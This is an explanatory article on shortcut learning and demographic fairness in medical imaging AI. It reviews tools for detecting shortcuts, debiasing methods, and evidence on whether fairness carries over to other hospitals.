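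DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to explain what a model relies on before anyone uses it on patients. The usual tool for this is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Banerjee and colleagues are warier of these maps, citing evaluations that found them of limited use and hard to reproduce. They add that an evaluator without medical knowledge will struggle to recognize a shortcut in one.

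The COVID study suggests that heat maps are useful for finding possible shortcuts and experiments for testing them. Its heat maps often highlighted the letters marking left and right, so the researchers swapped these markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. The predicted odds moved with the marker, and by significantly more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

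Someone still has to know which cues are medically meaningless, so the review recommends putting clinicians and engineers on the same team. But clinicians can't anticipate every cue. Gichoya told her audience she was surprised when her group plotted the features of Emory's chest X-rays and the images clustered by whether the heart-monitor leads had clips or buttons.

### Software that looks for shortcuts

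The review lists twelve toolkits for measuring bias, such as AIF360 and Fairlearn. Half of them also offer ways to reduce it. Developers have used such tools since 2015, mostly outside medicine. Several of the best-known toolkits analyze tables of predictions, so they can be used to detect that a model makes more errors in one group, but they don't identify what in the image caused those errors.

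Newer software examines the model's features. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detectors in one package. One of its developers, Leo Anthony Celi, also co-wrote the pitfalls paper with Gichoya. The detectors check for signs that the features still reveal a patient's sex, age or race after accounting for the diagnosis. Some train a small classifier to predict the attribute, some look for clusters, and some compare predictions between groups.

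To check the detectors, the researchers generated artificial features with either no shortcut or one of known strength, and ran twelve detectors on them. Three flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the twelve to flag a shortcut eliminated the false alarms, but it also makes the package insensitive. Only five flagged a weak shortcut, and no more than eight flagged one of any strength. Four of the twelve depend on signals from training that the artificial data lacked.

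The results on real X-rays are harder to interpret. For race, six or seven of 13 detectors raised an alarm on the Stanford images and five did on the Boston images. Without the three detectors that always raise an alarm, the counts fall to three or four of ten and two of ten. The pattern of alarms was also identical for age and race within every model, which suggests that the yes-or-no thresholds hide real differences. The small linear classifiers often used to test for demographic encoding detected sex but missed race, while other methods flagged both, so an audit that used only those classifiers could wrongly clear a model. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct alarm shows only that a model encodes an attribute, not that it relies on the attribute or causes harm.

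A team at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, audits the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call their method G-AUDIT. It builds on the group's earlier *Data AUDIT* (2023), and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the new study has appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. The method scores each recorded attribute *A*, such as age or clinic, on two scales. The first is utility, or how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

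utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the method adjusts the result for chance. The second scale is detectability, or how well a network can identify the attribute from the image. An attribute can become a shortcut only if the network can detect it in the image and it helps the network predict the disease during training.

Drenkow and colleagues tried this on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task of telling malignant from benign lesions.

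| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes describe how someone took the picture. Image size probably stands in for the camera or the clinic, and a network could still infer the original size after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin color, by contrast, had no value as a shortcut to the diagnosis in this collection, although a test of encoding alone might have flagged it. A model could still perform worse on dark skin for other reasons, such as having too few examples.

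To estimate how much a shortcut could hurt performance, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, made it about as informative as the riskiest attributes, and then reversed its meaning in the test set. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because at a new hospital a cue is more likely to be missing or uninformative than reversed.

The audit can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. If one clinic photographs lesions beside a ruler and nobody records it, the audit may flag the clinic but won't identify the ruler. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real risk factor, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to medical experts. They tested the method on skin images, clinical notes and intensive-care records, but not on X-rays.

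### Changing the training data

The review groups the remedies for a known shortcut by whether they come before, during or after training. The most obvious one before training is to balance the data, which can mean including equal numbers from each group or making the disease equally common in each. The review cites Larrazabal and colleagues, who found little bias when training sets held equal numbers of men and women. Equal numbers give the network enough examples of each sex, but it can still use sex as a cue if the disease is more common in one. Zech and colleagues balanced disease rates in a training set where both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

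Resampling can also make things worse. Gichoya and her co-authors point out in the pitfalls paper that bystanders are less likely to give CPR to Black and Hispanic people whose hearts stop. Those who live long enough to be scanned may differ from those who died, and training a network on the survivors' images more often won't make the data represent the patients who are missing.

Another option is to generate the images a dataset lacks. Gichoya and colleagues asked RoentGen, a model that produces chest X-rays from text, for pneumothorax with and without chest tubes. The tubes came out in fragments, and the images without tubes showed no obvious pneumothorax. A developer would need images of pneumothorax without tubes to break the link between tube and disease. However, a handful of images from one early generator is weak evidence about newer ones.

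Developers can also mark the disease in the image, as Rueckel and colleagues did by having experts outline the air pocket of a pneumothorax. Gichoya likes such outlines because they show a radiologist which part of the image the model should use, but she told the critical-care doctors that outlines can also introduce shortcuts. In four public collections of skin images, the malignant lesion is usually in the middle of the picture. A model can learn to associate that position with cancer, and it performs worse when the lesion is off-center.

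Using better labels may help and require less effort. Gichoya is the last author of a 2025 conference abstract by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, which used 243,331 chest X-rays from Boston. The researchers trained each model twice, once with labels that a rule-based program extracted from the radiologists' reports and once with labels from a large language model. They measured the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients.

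| Model | Gap, rule-based labels | Gap, language-model labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.071 | 0.054 | 24% |
| RadDINO | 0.085 | 0.068 | 19% |
| Google's CXR Foundation | 0.066 | 0.054 | 18% |

Gaps between the youngest and oldest adults fell by 35 to 46%. Switching to a foundation model, by contrast, did not reliably narrow the racial gap. Khosravi and colleagues think the new labels were more accurate and consistent. If so, part of the improvement may come from more accurate scoring instead of better predictions. Wrong labels make correct predictions count as errors, and that may have happened more often in one group. Scoring both versions against labels from radiologists would show how much the predictions themselves improved. Even with the new labels, a gap of five to seven percentage points remained.

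### Training against the shortcut

The main remedy during training is adversarial, and it works like the reversed signal in the shortcut test of Brown and colleagues. A second output learns to identify, say, the scanner, while the network's features change to help the diagnosis and hinder that output. In the simplest form, training adjusts the features to minimize

diagnosis loss − λ × scanner loss

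where λ sets how much weight to give to hiding the scanner.

The review cites a network by Dinsdale and colleagues that estimated age from brain MRI. Before debiasing, a scan's site of origin could be identified from the network's features with 96% accuracy. Debiasing reduced this to 56% and made the age estimates only slightly worse. How much site information remained depends on the number of sites. An accuracy of 56% would be close to chance with two equally common sites, but well above it with three, where chance is about 33%.

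Correa and colleagues proposed a two-step version with what they call partial learning. In such a scheme, a network first learns the diagnosis, and adversarial training then adjusts only part of the network, which limits the loss of diagnostic performance. According to the review, the method reduced disparities in one radiology task and one dermatology task while preserving performance on internal and external data.

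DeGrave and colleagues explain that adversarial training needs both ill and healthy patients from each source. If every ill patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another, hiding the source also hides the disease. An attribute may also remain in the model even when a second output fails to detect it. In the *SHORTKIT-ML* study, linear classifiers missed race where other detectors found signs of it.

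### Adjusting a finished model

After training, developers can change how they turn the network's scores into decisions without changing the network itself. The most common approach aims for equalized odds, where ill patients have the same chance of being flagged in every group, and so do healthy patients. If a threshold of 0.5 catches 90% of ill patients in one group and 70% in another, lowering the threshold for the second group would catch more of its ill patients but also cause more false alarms.

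Separate thresholds for each group work well if the model ranks patients equally well in both groups but gives one group lower scores, which is roughly the pattern Lotfinia and colleagues found for race. They can't fix poor ranking. A pneumothorax model that relies on chest tubes will still rank many patients with an untreated pneumothorax below healthy patients, whatever the threshold. Thresholds set by race also require the hospital to know and use each patient's race.

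The review mentions one method that changes the network after training. Marcinkevičs and colleagues reduced the disparity in a trained chest X-ray classifier's classifications by fine-tuning it and pruning it, which means removing some of its internal parts.

In the pitfalls paper, Gichoya and her co-authors warn against relying on mathematical definitions of fairness alone, partly because there are several and someone has to choose among them. One common version of demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. If a disease is twice as common in one group, even a perfect model would fail that test. Gichoya and her co-authors want developers to work with clinicians, patients and communities to decide what bias means for a given model.

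### Shortcuts worth keeping

Banerjee and colleagues challenge the field to use shortcuts that reduce existing disparities, rather than remove every shortcut. Their example is Pierson and colleagues' knee-pain algorithm, mentioned earlier. Similar models can also recognize a patient's race with high accuracy, and Banerjee and colleagues say it is unclear whether that ability contributes to the benefit.

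The algorithm may detect damage in the knee that the standard scale overlooks, in which case it isn't using a shortcut and a surgeon has something to treat. Or it may detect that a patient is Black and raise the score because Black patients in the training data reported more pain. That would narrow the gap on average without revealing anything about the individual knee. Retraining the model to encode race less strongly and checking whether the benefit remained would help distinguish these explanations. The review includes a call for more work on separating spurious confounders from significant ones, but no procedure for doing so.

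### Putting a model to work

The pitfalls paper's main cautionary example comes from outside radiology. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sold a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a test at Michigan Medicine, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It identified 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and such an order, like a chest tube, means somebody already suspects the problem.

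Gichoya and her co-authors advise hospitals not to expect a model to work well as delivered. A hospital needs its own test set, checked by local clinicians and large enough to examine subgroups, and it may have to recalibrate the model to its own patients. Hospitals can't rely on developers to have done this already. Of 151 imaging products the FDA cleared by November 2021, 34% had validation data from more than one institution, and only 4% came with patient demographics.

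Clinicians do not reliably catch a model's mistakes. In a study that Gichoya and her colleagues cite, pathologists used an algorithm to classify liver cancers. Their accuracy did not improve when the algorithm was right, and it fell when the algorithm was wrong. Models also give no warning when an image is unlike anything in their training data, and instead return a confident-looking guess. Gichoya and her colleagues therefore ask hospitals to keep monitoring a model after installation, because a software update or a new scanner can break it without anyone noticing.

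## Do models with their demographic shortcuts removed stay fair at another hospital?

Many hospitals use imaging models that someone else trained. A developer may have removed a demographic shortcut and shown that the model makes similar errors across groups of the developer's own patients, but the hospital that buys it has different patients and machines. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the study on encoding and fairness gaps mentioned earlier, tested whether this fairness carries over. Gichoya is the third of its five authors, and the other four worked at MIT.

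### 3,456 models from one hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. They trained one for each combination of four tasks (pleural effusion, pneumothorax, enlarged heart and "no finding"), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training algorithms, 12 settings and three random starts.

Besides ordinary training, they used ReSample, which balances the groups in the training data, and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. DANN and CDANN use adversarial training to remove the demographic attribute from the network's features, and CDANN does this separately for ill and healthy patients. The sixth method averages the network's weights during training and doesn't use group labels.

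For each attribute, the researchers compared two groups, such as patients aged 80 and over with those aged 18 to 40. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between the two groups' rates of the error most likely to leave an ill patient untreated. That error is a missed case for the three diseases, and calling an ill patient healthy for "no finding".

They measured how strongly each trained network encoded demographics, using much the same method as Gichoya's 2021 preprint. They froze the network, trained a logistic regression to predict the patient's demographic group from the network's features, and used that classifier's AUROC on new patients as the score.

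Finally, they tested the networks on five outside collections.

| Collection | Images | "No finding" | Aged 80 or over | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston (training) | 357,167 | 39.8% | 15.1% | yes |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 16.0% | yes |
| NIH, Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 0.9% | no |
| SIIM, Bethesda | 11,582 | not labeled | 0.9% | no |
| PadChest, Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 22.6% | no |
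| VinDr, Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 5.1% | no |

Only Stanford recorded race, so everything the study found about racial fairness outside Boston comes from a single hospital.

### Closing the gap in Boston

With ordinary training, the error rates of the two age groups differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Squaring these correlations shows that about two thirds of the variation in fairness goes with encoding in the first case, and about one third in the last.

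Debiasing worked well on new patients from the same hospital. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest groups. GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap with a similar AUROC.

For "no finding", the networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in the calibration of their predicted probabilities. The correlation between the two was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Fairer networks also did worse on two other measures of accuracy, average precision and the F1 score.

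Equal error rates and calibration can conflict when a disease is more common in one group than another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients in both age groups. If 20% of the older patients and 5% of the younger patients are ill, then 67% of the flagged older patients have the disease, but only 30% of the flagged younger patients do. A flag therefore corresponds to a different probability of disease in each group. If training makes the distribution of scores the same for ill patients in both groups, and the same for healthy patients in both groups, this problem occurs at every score, and a predicted probability of 60% can't be right for both groups. Equalizing errors at a single threshold is less strict, and calibrated scores can sometimes achieve it.

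### Fairness at a new hospital

Networks that had a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have one on the outside data, but their fairness was much less predictable. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap outside ranged from 0.98 (effusion and age) to negative values such as −0.50 (pneumothorax, and sex and race combined). It was positive but below 0.5 in three combinations and negative in five, where the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

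Part of this unpredictability may come from how the researchers combined the data. Unless they stated otherwise, they merged the five outside collections into one test set. Patients over 80 are common in the Spanish data and very rare in the NIH data, so a gap between age groups in the merged set is partly a gap between hospitals. The same problem affected the pooled data of Lotfinia and colleagues. In that data, 40 of 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, but none did within a single hospital.

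Yang and colleagues also split the outside gap into parts:

outside gap = original gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

Each change is the group's error rate at the new hospital minus its error rate at the old one. The paper's example uses a "no finding" model trained at Stanford and tested in Boston, the reverse of the main experiment. At Stanford, the model called ill patients healthy 0.1 points less often for women than for men, which was not a significant difference. In Boston, the women's rate rose by 3.9 points and the men's by 0.8. The formula gives −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0, while the paper reports a gap of 3.2. Rounding can only just explain the difference.

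The model had almost no gap at Stanford, so a developer checking it there would have had no reason to worry about women. Nearly all of the new gap came from women's images in Boston. The formula is an accounting identity, so a developer can use it to locate the problem but not to explain why the move affected women more.

### Choosing a model for patients nobody has seen

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the buyer's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only Boston data, after discarding models whose AUROC was too far below the best. They tested each choice in 42 outside settings, which covered every available combination of collection, task and attribute, and compared it with an "oracle" choice, the model that was fairest on the outside data.

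Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training algorithms, DANN had the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

These are the study's most useful results, but they are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The paper gives a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ for the first comparison. A test on 42 settings per side could not produce so small a value, so the test presumably compared the 1,000 resampled averages, and drawing more resamples would have lowered the *p*-value further. Only eight of the 42 settings involve race. Some of the others rest on very few patients, since only 44 of the Hanoi images (about 0.7%) show a pneumothorax. MIT's article describes a more modest benefit, with adversarially debiased models "slightly" fairer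 on new patients than those trained to protect the worst-off group.

Gichoya gave a stronger summary in her Society of Critical Care Medicine talk, saying that "the most important thing is to remove the shortcuts" and that the other strategies gained less. The average results outside Boston support her, but the Boston results don't, because GroupDRO also closed gaps there without trying to hide the attribute. Her summary also leaves out the paper's main warning, that a model debiased at one hospital may be unfair at the next.

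### Does the encoding cause the gap?

The correlations alone can't establish that imaging models use demographic shortcuts, though the abstract says the study confirms this. The researchers acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The networks also differed in their settings, and a setting that lets a network learn more detail of every kind could both strengthen its encoding of age and make its errors more unequal. The adversarial results are better evidence because the researchers deliberately reduced the encoding, but this may also have removed other information, as in the shortcut test of Brown and colleagues.

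Two studies from 2026 intervened on the features more directly, with different results. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier could read from the frozen features of foundation models. They then trained small diagnostic networks on the remaining features, using Stanford X-rays. The underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points with BiomedCLIP's features and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO's. The AUROC dropped by only 0.01 to 0.02.

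The results were weaker for race. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty range for that drop included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. Erasure can also overshoot. BiomedCLIP underdiagnosed patients over 80 slightly less often than the reference group before the erasure and slightly more often after it. The erasure was incomplete, since a nonlinear classifier could still identify sex from the RAD-DINO features almost perfectly.

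Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used the Boston data to remove race from the features of six foundation models in a similar way. The average racial gap in AUROC went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), which are correlated with race, widened the gap to 0.079. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that the early layers of RAD-DINO encoded race less strongly than the late ones (an AUROC of about 0.87 against 0.95). But classifiers built on the early layers had the largest differences between subgroups.

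These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Kim's and Gupta's groups compared AUROCs, while Askari and Golnari, like Yang and colleagues, counted errors at a fixed threshold. If encoded age mainly pushes one group's scores up or down, erasing it would change the errors but not the AUROC. That would also fit what Lotfinia and colleagues found for race, though not what they found for age, where the ranking often differed too.

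### When removing information does harm

Yang and colleagues suggest that when an attribute affects the risk of disease, a model should rely on it as much as its true effect justifies, rather than ignore it.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, put a minimum on the cost of hiding such an attribute completely. A model whose features look the same in two groups overall must satisfy demographic parity, the equal-shares rule described earlier. When the disease is more common in one group, that forces errors:

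*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ |*π*₁ − *π*₂|

Here *e* is a model's error rate in each group, and *π* is the share of the group that is ill. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have an enlarged heart, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Hiding the attribute separately among the ill and the healthy avoids this minimum, because the model can still flag more people in the group with more disease.

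The researchers tried both methods on Stanford X-rays after removing half of the women with the disease to make it much rarer in women.

| Task and method | AUROC for reading sex | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sex hidden overall | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sex hidden within ill and healthy | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
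| Enlarged heart, ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sex hidden overall | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sex hidden within ill and healthy | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On the X-rays, both methods made error rates more equal across groups but calibration less equal, and neither lowered the diagnostic AUROC by more than 0.01. The new bias in error rates mentioned in the paper's title appeared in some of its non-medical data. In one dataset, hiding the attribute overall raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier debiasing methods helped because they left some demographic encoding in place. They recommend keeping only as much of it as accurate and fair prediction requires. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they chose, from the networks that were still accurate, the one that encoded the least demographic information.

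The same analysis may help explain why a model that is fair at one hospital can be unfair at another. Suppose the new hospital differs only in how common the disease is in each group. A model with the attribute hidden separately among ill patients and among healthy patients will keep its equal error rates, but a model with the attribute hidden across all patients together will no longer flag equal shares of each group. If the images also differ, because of other scanners or sicker patients, neither guarantee holds.

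In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved limits on removing group information when the test patients resemble the training patients. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains that, under those conditions, removal can't be both effective and harmless. The case for removal therefore depends on distribution shift, where Yang and colleagues found that DANN had an advantage.

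Evidence from outside hospitals is still limited. Askari and Golnari tested their erasure method only on Stanford patients, and Gupta and colleagues used only Boston data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) did include tests at outside hospitals. Pretraining on artificial X-rays hardly changed the fairness gap in Boston but reduced it by 16% on average at the outside hospitals, where it also raised AUROC by 7.3%. This approach doesn't try to hide demographics. It may work because when a model loses less accuracy at a new hospital, the loss can differ less between patient groups.

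### Who has to check

Yang and colleagues conclude that a developer's assurance that a model was fair when tested is not enough. They want hospitals to keep monitoring the model's performance, overall and for each group, as well as patient outcomes. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, told MIT that hospitals should test outside models on their own data and train their own models if they have enough data.

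Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the decision threshold for each group before retraining a model, which would take more work. Among Boston patients under 40, their models typically detected a finding in 70% of the White patients' X-rays that showed it, but in only 50% of the Hispanic patients'. They did not test whether new thresholds would close this gap.

According to Yang and colleagues, the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI in 2024 and relied on the developer's own assessment. By May of that year, it had authorized 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology. Hospitals also have duties under a federal civil rights rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. As issued in 2024, the rule required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.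 An X-ray model that infers race from the pixels fits that wording poorly, because race is not one of its inputs.

Federal requirements were being narrowed by late 2026, according to Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (2026). It is unclear how far this will affect the Section 1557 duties or the FDA's review of imaging software. Runquist places responsibility on the executives who buy these tools, and offers them an equity checklist to use before purchase and sample contract clauses for vendors.

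Local testing also takes more patients than many hospitals have. Suppose a model calls 20% of ill men and 23.2% of ill women healthy, the same gap as in the Stanford example. A hospital would need about 2,600 ill men and 2,600 ill women with reliable diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients.
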